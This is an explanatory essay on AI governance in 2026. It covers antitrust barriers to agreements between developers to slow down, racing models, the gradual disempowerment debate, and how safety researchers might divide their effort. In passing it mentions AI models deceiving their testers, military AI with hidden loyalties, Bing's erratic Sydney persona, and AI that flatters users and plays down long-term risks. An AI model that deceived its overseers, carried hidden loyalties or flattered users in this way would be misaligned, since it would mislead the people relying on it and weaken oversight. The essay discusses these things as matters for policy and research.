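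In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring how fast the companies were moving by pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training (lower is better). He published OpenAI's figures going back to GPT-3.5 and proposed that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. A company would not pass a limit until it was good enough at understanding and monitoring its AI. For example, it might have to show that it could reliably catch a model deceiving its testers before training the next one. On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that the companies agree on such limits, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

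Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026), which gave Anthropic's loss figures, and he offered to work on shared measures. But he argued that loss would make a poor limit by itself, because it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. The limit would also be easy to game, because a company that had reached it could put its effort into reinforcement learning and end up with a much stronger model at the same loss.

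Kaplan and Pachocki therefore agree about the purpose and disagree mainly about the measure. But neither a better measure nor goodwill would make the agreement legal.

### Why an agreement to wait can be illegal

A company that holds back a better product can lose customers to its rivals, unless they all agree to hold it back. Such an agreement could relieve the pressure on safety, but it may break the law because it leaves customers with nowhere else to go. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for colluding with Daimler over diesel exhaust. The carmakers had the technology to clean exhaust better than the law required, and had agreed not to compete on it.

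Good intentions are a weak defence in competition law. An American engineers' society banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), holding that a court should consider how an agreement affects competition, not whether competition is good in that industry.

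American courts treat some agreements, such as fixing prices, as illegal in themselves. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to it. The proposals for AI probably vary widely in legal risk. Shared safety tests resemble ordinary product standards, which courts often accept. A ceiling on how capable models may be looks more like an agreement to restrict output.

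On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on behalf of paying users across the country. They argue that a coordinated slowdown would make their subscriptions worth less (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They object to a private deal among rivals, but not to a company slowing down on its own or to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption.

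The plaintiffs may find it hard to prove that there was an agreement. Musk responded to the essay only with "Dario is right", which is not a contract. But courts can infer an agreement from public statements and matching behavior, and plaintiffs who win an American antitrust case can recover three times their losses. Kaplan describes Pachocki's idea as companies "individually" adopting common limits, and that word matters because four companies that independently choose the same limit have not conspired. However, posts in which they urge one another to choose it would be useful evidence for the plaintiffs.

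### Legal ways to cooperate

Companies that want to coordinate on safety have several options in the United States, with different strengths.

| Route | What it offers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A letter from the Justice Department or an opinion from the FTC | Advance notice of whether officials would object to a particular plan | Does not prevent private lawsuits |
| A standards body | An open process for agreeing on safety tests | Suits tests better than limits on capability |
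| An exemption passed by Congress | Protection from officials and private plaintiffs | Hard to pass, and could shelter a cartel |
| An agreement sponsored by the government | A legal defence, as with medical supplies during the pandemic | Needs a willing administration |
| A safety law | Binds every company, so they need no agreement | Slow, and does not bind foreign developers |

Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver" that would let companies hold certain safety conversations without the government taking part. Altman didn't think companies needed to wait for an exemption or a law before starting work. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller also thinks companies have more room to cooperate than the argument over a waiver suggests.

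The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, put the question to a panel of unnamed antitrust experts for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most of them oppose a formal exemption but would welcome guidance from officials. One points out that industries have often used safety as cover for standards that hurt competition. Another thinks the engineers' case may prevent officials from trading off competition against safety at all, and prefers guidance because officials can withdraw it when the technology changes. A third would rather have regulation in advance, arguing that the leading developers have already shown that their incentives are wrong. These individual opinions are not a survey of the profession, but they suggest that shared tests have a much better chance than a shared pause.

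Congress has shown some interest in an antitrust exemption. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*, reports that Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced a bill in July that would let AI companies share information about threats. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators also tried to add an AI exemption to the annual defense bill. Permission to share threat information would be useful but would not cover an agreement to delay a model.

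The Trump administration is hostile to anything broader. Ferguson said in September, speaking for himself, that people should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption. He explained that the regulations could keep new competitors out while the exemption let the existing ones cooperate (Godoy 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). By October the administration was calling the request "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Some critics of big business agree. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse", though they also propose a structure for safety talks.

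Ferguson's suspicion is reasonable, since established companies gain from rules that small ones can't afford to follow. It applies less to talks where officials are present and publish the minutes. But President Trump has rejected calls for regulation as well. Without a law, a waiver or sponsored talks, each company can still slow down alone, but their employees said competitive pressure prevents this.

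Exemptions are no easier to get in Europe. Constantin points out that the European Commission stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004, so companies have to judge for themselves whether an agreement is legal. The Commission's only soft safe harbour for standards agreed between competitors covers sustainability. A global company would have to satisfy both US and EU law, and a US waiver would not bind the Commission.

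### Few developers or many

People who worry about an AI race often prefer a small number of developers. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a simple model of why. Each team has some level of ability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest ability minus safety wins. The chance that the winner's AI causes a disaster is 1 minus the winner's level of safety.

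Suppose the leading team has an ability of 1.5, and its only rival has an ability of 1.2 and a safety level of 0.5. The rival scores 0.7, so the leader can win with a safety level just under 0.8 and a 20% risk of disaster. Now add a third team with an ability of 1.4 and a safety level of 0.5. It scores 0.9, so the leader has to cut its safety level to just under 0.6, and the risk doubles to 40%. (A third team with an ability of 1.0 would have changed nothing, so how close the rivals are matters as well as how many there are.)

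Armstrong and colleagues also found that the danger can increase when teams know more about one another's progress, because each can see how much safety it must give up to win. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's loss figures would help its competitors (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026). Checking whether companies were keeping to a limit would require the same figures, so publishing them makes most sense as part of an agreement and could do some harm if no agreement follows.

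The argument for having many AI developers is that it limits the power of any one of them. A company with the only very strong AI could dictate terms to its customers and perhaps to governments, and its leaders would be better placed to help someone seize control of the state. Several comparable companies can test one another's claims, and an engineer who objects to a secret project at one can work elsewhere. But competition weakens some safeguards, as it did when the Pentagon turned from Anthropic to OpenAI.

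Counting companies can also be misleading. Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic, and developers that look independent may rely on the same few cloud providers. If those providers all withdrew their services under political pressure, having ten developers would offer little more protection than having two.

An agreement on limits could relieve some of this conflict. A merger between two of the four leading companies would slow the race by removing a competitor, but it would also concentrate power. A limit that all four accepted would slow the race without combining any of them. However, it would not bind developers in China, and the companies might exclude newcomers if they wrote the terms themselves. For both reasons, it would be better for a government to write the limit, provided that it could be trusted to do so.

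### The five tests

Competition authorities have paid attention to AI since at least 2023, and they had a clear mandate in the WhatsApp case. That mandate doesn't cover a company that becomes powerful simply by building the best AI, or one that uses its wealth to influence politicians. It also doesn't allow the authorities to order a slowdown. They can say they won't object to one, but safety agencies or legislators would have to decide how capable AI may become.

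Competition regulators have strong powers, but their cases are slow. The US Justice Department sued Google over its search business in October 2020 and got a ruling on remedies in September 2025. By then chatbots had changed the market so much that the judge cited them as a reason for milder remedies. Europe's temporary orders partly address this delay, and ordinary cases would have more time to finish if AI developed slowly.

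Incentives are more worrying, because an official who approves a cartel will get the blame for higher prices, but the FTC is unlikely to be blamed for a race that ends badly. Political pressure adds to the problem. Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners in March 2025, and Ferguson has said the president will set the government's AI policy. An administration that directs competition cases could go easy on companies that do as it asks and pursue those that refuse, which would concentrate power further.

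Competition authorities are weakest at foresight, because they mainly study products that companies sell. A developer might keep its strongest model for its own use, to speed up research, trade shares or plan its lobbying. That model would have no price, customers or market share, so an ordinary market inquiry could easily miss it. Legislators could require large developers to tell a regulator what their internal models can do and who has access to them.

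## Gradual disempowerment and who works on it

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces people step by step, without a machine takeover or a coup. It could happen even if AI develops slowly and alignment is easy. Economists study wages, competition regulators study markets, and AI ethics researchers study people whom AI systems have hurt. Gradual disempowerment concerns all three groups, and each might do its own part well while nobody works on the whole problem.

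### Institutions that need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways people keep institutions serving their interests. The explicit way is to vote, strike, boycott or buy something else. The implicit way works because institutions need people. A government that wants tax revenue has to keep its workers reasonably healthy and educated, and a ruler who wants to crush a protest needs soldiers willing to shoot. The implicit way may matter more, but it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever lived in a society without it.

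Consumer spending accounts for about 70% of US GDP, and roughly 60% of GDP pays for labor, so the economy consists mostly of people earning money by making things for other people and spending it on what others make. If AI does the work, most people lose their wages, and with them much of their say in what the economy produces. Firms that require a person to check every decision lose business to firms that don't. People also stop learning skills they expect AI to take over, which speeds up the change.

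Culture, meaning beliefs, customs, art and media, has always needed people to sustain it, so an ideology that ruined its believers tended to die out with them. AI systems that write, recommend and discuss content could keep a harmful ideology going with far fewer believers. A small early example is Sydney, an erratic personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted its outbursts online, the posts entered the training data of later models, and people found they could easily get other companies' models to behave the same way.

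States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. This need has pushed governments to build schools and extend the vote. In rentier states, which are funded by oil or similar income, rulers depend less on their citizens and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. AI could put many more governments in that position.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy, culture and the state may not keep one another in check, because fixing a problem in one can worsen problems in another. Suppose most people lose their wages, and the state taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income. People have enough to live on, but they now depend on a government that no longer depends on them. If the state also protects them from manipulative AI content, it gains control over what they read. More democracy would help with both problems, but it would also make outcomes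 depend more on voters' beliefs, which AI increasingly shapes.

The result could be relative or absolute disempowerment. In the relative version, people live comfortably but decide less and less. The paper compares this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than before but whose cultures have little influence on the states around them. In the absolute version, AI-run businesses outbid humans for land and energy until some people can no longer afford necessities. Neither version requires any AI system to disobey its developers.

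### Four premises

Much of the argument depends on AI replacing people at nearly everything, including making decisions. As long as some essential tasks need people, those who do them keep some bargaining power, just as they keep their wages in many of the economists' models.

It also depends on institutions neglecting people they don't need, but the evidence for this is mixed. Retired people do little paid work, yet most rich democracies spend heavily on them. They vote, and many have children who work. People could keep the vote after AI arrives, but having a working relative would be little protection once hardly anyone worked. Norway was a stable democracy when it struck oil in 1969 and still is, so strong institutions may survive a windfall, although Norway still needed its workers throughout.

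*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses the rentier comparison to argue for taxing the use of AI models before governments lose interest in their citizens. Its claim that most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty is wrong. Both governments spend a great deal on their citizens, who can't vote them out. The two countries are therefore better evidence for relative disempowerment than for absolute disempowerment.

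The loss of influence would also have to be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of possible routes to catastrophe, counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have no realistic way of regaining their influence. People already leave interest rates to central bankers and diagnoses to doctors, but they can still change the rules or the people in charge. On this view, a parliament that lets AI draft its laws is in much less danger than one that could no longer write a law without it.

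Finally, resistance would have to fail. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the gradual scenarios include plenty of feedback that speeds the decline but none that slows it, and describe a society that doesn't resist. But people act on what they expect, as when depositors who fear that a bank will fail withdraw their money and make it fail. Fear of AI could therefore cause serious conflict well before AI has replaced most workers, and that conflict might stop gradual disempowerment or turn it into something more violent.

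There are already signs of resistance. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, cites a Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 57% of Americans opposed building a data center in their community. But opposing a data center is easier than giving up a useful assistant, and someone who opposes one may still ask a chatbot how to vote.

### Whether aligned AI would prevent it

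The most detailed criticism is *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* by Davidson (2025), who worries more about coups. Davidson accepts that AI could disempower most people but doubts that it would disempower everyone if alignment were solved. Davidson argues that somebody has to own the machines, so when wages disappear, the income goes to human owners. Governments could tax that income, give every citizen a sum to invest and let them spend only the returns, so that people wouldn't rely on a new payment every year. People with money would also still decide which books and films succeed.

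As for the state, a few dozen people run the leading governments and AI companies. Truthful AI advisers could warn them that they were about to lose control, and they would have strong reason to listen. Davidson therefore expects extreme concentration of power. He guesses that the disempowerment of all humans, with alignment solved, is ten times less likely than either concentrated power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

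He also questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad, because people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and refusing to let a well-aligned AI decide could be a grave mistake. He thinks much of the work can wait, because a gradual problem gives people time to understand it and strong AI to help them solve it, whereas by the time a takeover or a coup is obvious, it may be too late to act.

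Kulveit replied in the comments that ownership is worth only as much as the state's willingness to enforce it. People can also keep formal authority but lose actual control. Britain's tax office still collects revenue in His Majesty's name, but the King has almost no say in how much it collects or where the money goes. A ministry's AI might similarly serve the ministry rather than the minister. The humans at the top may end up approving whatever the AI proposes if it serves the state as an institution, while an AI that serves the president personally means the country has become a dictatorship.

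Another commenter argued that the history of monarchy looks more like a violent takeover than a gradual one, since Charles I and Louis XVI were executed and James II was deposed. The commenter thought persuasion had also played a part, because aristocrats read Voltaire, who was much wittier than their defenders. But AI might make wit easy to produce. If 1% of the spending on AI content went to the human side, its material might be about as engaging as what the other 99% paid for, and people could choose the side they preferred.

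Davidson then tried to build the strongest version of the scenario. In it, about twenty companies sell AI that flatters its users and plays down long-term risks, most customers prefer it, and people excuse the result with new ideologies. Everyone else sees the few people who want truthful AI as troublemakers. He found this more convincing than he had expected, though still unlikely.

Davidson seems right that total disempowerment is harder to explain than concentrated power. But for nearly everyone, losing all influence to a few dozen people would be about as bad as losing it to nobody in particular. Federal AI documents also barely address concentrated power. Davidson makes a good case for delaying research, which will be easier once there is more to observe. His case is weaker for delaying laws that protect citizens' influence, because these are easiest to pass while governments still need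 citizens.

Some alignment researchers go further and say that if aligned AI is built, it will later solve gradual disempowerment, and if it isn't, people are doomed anyway. But a company or government will have built that AI, and by then weaker AI will already have changed what that company or government wants.

### The shell game

In early 2025 a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* compared conversations about it to a shell game, because listeners tended to answer a problem in one part of society by relying on another. When told that AI might take away most people's economic power, they said the state would redistribute the money. When told that the state might stop needing its citizens, they trusted culture and democratic institutions. When told that culture might drift too, they looked to economics or government for a remedy.

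Each answer makes sense by itself, because states do redistribute income and culture does restrain states. The pattern was especially common among specialists in one system, who understood their own subject well and assumed the other systems would keep working. The author also noticed that many people quickly changed the subject to a more familiar AI risk. Careers and grants depend on the familiar risks, and a problem spread over several disciplines is hard to fund. The author guessed that fewer than ten economists were taking the problem seriously.

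Some readers preferred a simpler explanation, that people hear a short summary, find it unlikely and move on, as they do with most ideas. One reader expected faster takeoff, more concentrated power and much more upheaval than the scenario allows. Another wanted a detailed account of what the state might look like in five years, since the paper offers mostly small examples and abstract mechanisms. These are good reasons for ignoring a paper, but they don't answer the shell-game objection, which is about whether the proposed rescues work together.

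Two papers from 2026 show that the objection still has force. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a new kind of company for AI agents, partly so that courts know whom to hold liable. It answers the worry that such companies would accumulate wealth and disempower people by saying that humans can tax them and will keep the power to vote and regulate. The legal proposal therefore depends on politics continuing to work. The token tax is supposed to protect citizens from a state that depends on AI revenue, but it would itself raise such revenue. It could still be worth having, especially if the law paid the money straight to citizens, but it wouldn't remove the problem.

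A similar disagreement arose when Forethought announced its launch in 2025 and somebody asked whether it would study gradual disempowerment. A member of the team said that colleagues' views varied, and gave three reasons for being less convinced:

- People would probably foresee the bad versions and stop them, especially with help from advanced AI.
- The likelier versions might be strange without being particularly bad.
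- It would be hard to steer history away from the versions that were bad.

A commenter objected that the first reason assumes other people will deal with any real problem. Foresight may not be enough, because in a social dilemma anyone who holds back alone loses, even if everyone can see the harm coming.

The team member's first reason is a forecast that could be correct. But the AI company employees who complained of competitive pressure in July 2026 had foreseen a danger and felt unable to stop, which is what the commenter described.

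### Who works on it in late 2026

In October 2026, CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* introduced gradual disempowerment to a general audience. The reporter had a fellowship from the Tarbell Center, a nonprofit that funds journalism about AI.

*A gradual disempowerment reading list* (Collins, 2026) names four organisations that work on the risk or at least mention it. The Alignment of Complex Systems group at Charles University in Prague includes one of the paper's two lead authors. The AI Objectives Institute, which has a stream of work on the subject, includes another of the six authors. For the other two, the Center for AI Safety and Secure AI Future, the list has only short quotations about human "enfeeblement".

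The list has ten core readings. Three appeared before *Gradual Disempowerment*, two summarise the idea, one is an interview with a co-author, and one is Davidson's critique. The other three are the paper itself, an essay called *The Intelligence Curse*, and a study of real conversations with Claude. One person compiled the list in May, so it will have gaps, and it doesn't show how many people work on the problem or how much money they have. But it suggests a small field in which the same names keep coming up.

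The study of conversations, Sharma, McCain and colleagues' *Who's in Charge?* (2026), shares two authors with *Gradual Disempowerment*. It looks for conversations that could leave users with a distorted picture of reality, with value judgements that aren't really their own, or acting against their own values. Merely deferring to the AI doesn't count. According to Collins, the potential for such harm appears to be increasing. The study gives researchers something to measure now, but one person letting Claude decide whether to end a relationship is very different from a society losing control of its economy. Sharma and colleagues suggest a possible link, which is that people will compete for influence with other people who use AI before they compete with AI itself.

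Other work from 2026 extends the argument to particular areas. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes governments that rush from one visible emergency to the next while people's role in the economy slowly shrinks. This pattern fits Congress, which made payments quickly in the pandemic but has neglected retraining. In the paper's scenario, elections continue, but representatives mostly ratify what AI recommends.

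*Memetic Capture* (2026), a policy framework, treats culture as where the decline begins, because people's values shape how they vote and what they regulate. It assumes that recommendation algorithms have already radicalised politics and shifted elections, but the evidence for this is mixed. Large experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election found that changing people's feeds for three months had little effect on their political attitudes.

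The guess about economists is probably out of date, since some leading economists now say their field should study decision-making power. But most economics research on AI is still about wages, growth and inequality, not whether people could lose the ability to change course.

### The dispute of November 2026

By autumn, the people running AI companies were publicly arguing about a version of the problem. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports a lecture by Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures. He said that much of the industry expected AI to take increasing control of companies and governments because people thought it was inevitable, rather than good. He urged his audience to reject that view. In November, OpenAI published a version of the lecture, *The Silent Consensus* (2026), as Ball's personal opinion.

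Mills (2026) reported on 25 November, in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI. Their reasoning resembles the argument that once self-driving cars are demonstrably safer, insisting on human drivers causes more deaths. Mills also quoted Anthropic's Dario Amodei saying that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, though he had also said that people should stay in charge of many decisions even if AI would make them better. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI had spoken out for keeping people in control.

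Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. According to Castro, he said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and that letting AI govern society is different from letting it finish a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He accused rivals of talking about human control without changing what they build. Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed with Amodei, while Axios stood by its report (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*). Five days later, OpenAI wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that AI should "maximize human empowerment".

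The most powerful people in the industry are paying attention to the subject, and none of these executives publicly favors an AI government. But the dispute was mostly about whether to hand over control deliberately, and gradual disempowerment can happen without that decision. A tax office can automate its audits, a court its first drafts and a political party its speeches. In each case, AI completes a task and a person remains formally in charge. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, enough of these tasks can change which people the government depends on, and Amodei's distinction doesn't prevent that.

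Amodei did say companies might have to slow or stop deployment if it threatened severe job losses, or if AI was building new AI without enough supervision. Slowing or stopping deployment to prevent job losses would address part of the problem, provided somebody could tell when it was necessary and had the authority to act.

### The five tests, pooled

| Test | What the communities offer together | What is missing |
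|---|---|---|
| Attention | Research on wages, chatbot dependence, market power and coups | Much work on how losses in one area weaken the others |
| Mandate | Powers over mergers, consumer harm, crime and benefits | Anyone responsible for the combined effect |
| Means | Taxes, courts, economic data and companies' usage records | An agreed measure of human influence |
| Incentive | Workers and voters have a great deal to lose | A reason for each firm or ministry to keep people it could replace |
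| Foresight | Economists' scenarios and executives' statements | Plans for a state that can manage without its citizens' work |

Incentives are the hardest part. A hospital that replaces its clerks with AI saves money, and its patients may get quicker appointments. The harm, a slightly weaker position for citizens in general, is spread across everybody, and nobody keeps track of it. Voters can normally use elections to press officials to reduce such harm. In this case the officials may depend on the same AI for advice, and voters may depend on it for news, so this check weakens as the problem grows. Dividing responsibility is therefore harder here than for hacking or discrimination, where a victim can at least complain to somebody who doesn't share the problem.

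Gradual disempowerment is also much harder to recognize than a chatbot that gives out bomb recipes, so company leaders are unlikely to delay a release because of it. Better measurement could help. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP separately from labor and capital, the share of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes, and the share of popular content that people create. They also suggest tracking the complexity of new laws, but this is a doubtful measure because tax codes were hard to read long before AI. Statistical offices could start collecting some of these figures soon. For corporate decisions, they would have to ask companies, and managers who approve AI recommendations with little review may sincerely report those decisions as their own.

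## How partial coverage changes where effort should go

Other people are usually handling part of an AI future already, so a safety researcher with a free year learns little by asking whether anyone is working on it. The researcher has to judge how much of that work counts and what it lacks. Philosophers of science have studied a simpler choice of this kind since 1990, namely how a community should divide its people among several approaches when nobody knows which will work.

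### Why not everyone should back the favorite

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagined chemists who want to find the structure of an important molecule. They can take X-ray photographs, or they can guess and build models. Everybody agrees that a chemist is more likely to succeed with X-rays, so they all use them. But only model-building would have worked on this molecule, so they never find the structure.

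In Kitcher's simplest version, *n* people using a method find the answer with probability *p* × (1 − e⁻ᵏⁿ), where *p* is the method's chance of success with unlimited workers and *k* measures how quickly extra workers help. Suppose 100 chemists can use X-rays or build models to find a structure, and at most one of the two methods can succeed. Let *p* be 0.6 for X-rays and 0.3 for models, and let *k* be 0.05. If all the chemists use X-rays, the community has a 60% chance of finding the structure. If 57 use X-rays and 43 build models, it has an 83% chance. With 100 chemists and this value of *k*, X-rays would have to be about 150 times as promising as models before it made sense to put everybody on them.

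In the 1920s and 1930s, calculations seemed to show that no force could move a continent, and most geologists rejected continental drift. A few, notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory. Kitcher thinks geology was better off because they persisted, even if the evidence at the time was against them.

But somebody has to choose the less promising method, and a chemist who only wants to be right won't. Kitcher argues that selfish chemists may do better. If they all want a prize, and everyone using the successful method is equally likely to win it, some will leave the crowded method for the one with fewer competitors. In the example they settle at 72 and 28, which gives the community an 81% chance of success, nearly as good as the best division.

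Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, used this idea to explain why the first person to make a discovery gets nearly all the credit. This priority rule steers people towards projects that are promising and uncrowded. It works best when a second success adds little, as when somebody works out a molecular structure that is already known.

AI safety rarely meets that condition. A second audit of a military AI system is worth having because the first may have missed something, and nobody wins a prize for preventing a coup. Romero (2017) argues in *Novelty vs. Replicability* that the priority rule discourages replication even in ordinary science. Strevens later examined in *Herding and the quest for credit* (2013) how the pursuit of credit can draw far too many people into one research program.

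The most damaging criticism for anyone who relies on "others" is that Kitcher's and Strevens's models assume scientists know what all their colleagues are working on. Muldoon and Weisberg (2011), in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, simulated 500 scientists who could see only those near them. The scientists chose between an easy project and a harder one that needed more people but was worth just as much. With full information, most of them correctly chose the harder project. When each could see about a third of the others, most chose the easy one. When each could see fewer than about an eighth, nobody worked on the harder project. They saw few colleagues, concluded that few people were available, and picked the project that a few people could finish.

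People who discount slow worlds may be making the opposite mistake, by assuming they have plenty of useful colleagues they don't know about. In both cases, people are guessing. Muldoon and Weisberg add that looking around doesn't help much, because scientists mostly know people who work on similar things. Safety researchers have the same difficulty, since they and ethics researchers mostly publish within their own groups.

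### A model with two futures

Futures resemble Kitcher's methods in that only one of them will happen. The illustrative model below applies the same reasoning to AI, using invented numbers.

It assumes logarithmic returns, meaning that each doubling of effort does about the same amount of good. Cotton-Barratt, in *Areas of endeavour*, explains why this is often a reasonable guess. Suppose a field has about as many problems that take ten years of work as problems that take a hundred or a thousand, and the hard ones are no more valuable than the easy ones. People solve the easy ones first, so they need about ten times as much effort for each new batch. Going from 10 workers to 20 then helps as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000, and the value of one more worker is inversely proportional to the number already there:

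marginal value = probability × stakes ÷ (own effort + *c* × others' effort)

"Own effort" is the number of safety workers on a future, "others' effort" is the number of outsiders, and *c* is the share of the outsiders' work that counts. If *c* is 0.1, 2,000 outsiders reduce the risk as much as 200 safety workers would.

Suppose the fast world has a probability of 0.2, 100 safety workers and no outsiders, while the slow world has a probability of 0.6, 10 safety workers and 2,000 outsiders, each counting as *c* safety workers. With equal stakes of 1, another worker on the fast world is worth 0.2 ÷ 100, or 0.002. Another worker on the slow world is worth 0.6 ÷ (10 + 2,000*c*), which is more than 0.002 whenever *c* is below 0.145. If the stakes in the slow world are only a third as large, perhaps because people could recover from most of its disasters, the threshold drops to 0.045.

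| *c* | Outsiders count as | Value of a slow-world worker relative to a fast-world worker, equal stakes | Same, with a third of the stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 workers | 30 | 10 |
| 0.045 | 90 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 200 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| 0.145 | 290 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| 0.3 | 600 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 2,000 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

Two people who agree about everything else, including how likely each future is, will reach opposite conclusions if one counts every outsider as a full colleague and the other counts none. The first will conclude that fast-world work is nearly seven times as valuable as slow-world work, and the second that slow-world work is thirty times as valuable as fast-world work.

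The best division of people is just as sensitive to *c*. If all 110 safety workers could move freely and the stakes were equal, 50 should work on the fast world and 60 on the slow one when *c* is 0.045, but all 110 should work on the fast world when *c* is 0.165.

Other assumptions move the threshold too:

- If the fast world also has 300 researchers at AI companies, and half of their work counts, the threshold for equal stakes rises from 0.145 to 0.37.
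- If the outsiders in the slow world grow from 2,000 to 6,000, it falls to 0.048.
- For a person who is three times as productive on fast-world problems, it is 0.045. An experienced alignment researcher may well be in this position, and an economist probably isn't.

Nobody has measured *c*. A very crude stand-in is the depth of coverage in Hung and colleagues' federal count, which is around 40% for cyberattacks and weapons and 5% for power centralization. The first is above 0.37, and the second is close to the lowest thresholds. This gives some reason to treat the two risks differently. But depth measures how detailed the coverage is, not how much it protects, so the comparison doesn't support using either number as an estimate of *c*.

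### Where the model fails

Often, the more work outsiders do, the more one additional person adds, because the outsiders' work is useless without something they don't have. A model with logarithmic returns implies the opposite because it counts outsiders' work as a substitute for one's own.

Suppose a safeguard works only if one missing piece is in place and everything else goes right. If the rest goes right with probability 0.2, raising the chance of having the piece from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.02 to the chance of success. If the rest goes right with probability 0.8, the same increase adds 0.08. Good work by outsiders that raises that probability from 0.2 to 0.8 therefore makes supplying the piece four times as valuable, whereas in the first model it would be a reason to put effort elsewhere.

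DNA order screening is close to the favorable case, since at the start of 2026 almost the only thing missing was a general legal duty to screen. A test for hidden loyalties in military AI is closer to the unfavorable case, because even a perfect test does little if the president can dismiss whoever runs it.

The share *c* can also be negative. A security agency's expertise in surveillance reduces the risk from criminals but increases the risk from a government that wants to misuse that expertise. Adding up all "work on misuse" as if it reduced risk would hide this. For a few people, *c* can be greater than 1. The official who drafts a country's law on automated dismissal may matter more than several safety researchers who write about it.

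Not every field has logarithmic returns. Cotton-Barratt expects the pattern to fail near the beginning and end of a field, and small fields are often near the beginning. In one of his examples, where people work on 100 problems at once, doubling total effort from 1,000 to 2,000 units cuts the value of further effort by a factor of 1.4, whereas logarithmic returns would halve it. In cases like this, crowding matters less than the table implies.

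Early work can also achieve almost nothing until there is enough of it. Kitcher models this with a second, S-shaped curve. If a method needs 50 people to reach its full potential, the first person contributes about 0.1% of that potential and the 26th about 3%. One person who moved to an empty field would then be wasting their time, but 25 who moved together would not. Kitcher's remedy is a laboratory whose director can move the whole staff together. For the slow world, this is an argument for funding a small institute rather than dividing the same money among lone researchers.

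Another difficulty is that other people's choices may be informative. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact*, an essay on the effective altruist habit of favoring neglected problems, points out that a problem may be short of money because informed people have looked at it and found little to do. It recommends looking for problems that others neglect for reasons unrelated to their importance, such as having different values.

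The five coverage tests help show when a group's neglect of a risk is evidence that the risk is small. If economists ignore a risk after studying it carefully, that is some evidence. If competition authorities ignore a company's political influence because their mandate doesn't include it, that is no evidence. The same goes for an AI company that ignores harm to people who aren't its customers.

### Four ways to respond

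A researcher who finds that others partly cover a future can leave it to them, supply a missing piece, connect two communities or do the work directly.

| Response | When it fits | Example | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it to others | One community can act and loses by failing to | Faults that a chatbot's customers notice | Everybody else leaves it too |
| Supply a missing piece | Others would act but lack one thing | Faster trials of whether AI helps novices in the laboratory | The rest fails anyway |
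| Connect two communities | One has the knowledge and another the power | Forecasts of job losses for Congress | Shared mistakes spread |
| Do the work directly | Nobody has a reason to do it | Methods for finding hidden loyalties | Too few people, and no mandate |

Leaving a problem to others is sometimes right, and it frees people for work that nobody else can do. AI companies will keep fixing broken code and invented facts without help from charities. But researchers should recheck the decision from time to time, because coverage can shrink. For example, a researcher who had left the security of small hospitals to CISA ought to have reconsidered after the agency's cuts in 2025.

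A good gap to work on is one where others are already waiting for a specific result. For example, trials of whether AI helps novices in the laboratory are too slow to keep up with new models. Governments, companies and biologists all want the answer, so a design that produced a reliable result in six weeks would probably be used immediately. An agreed measure of human influence over the economy would be just as original, but it isn't clear which official would do anything differently because of it.

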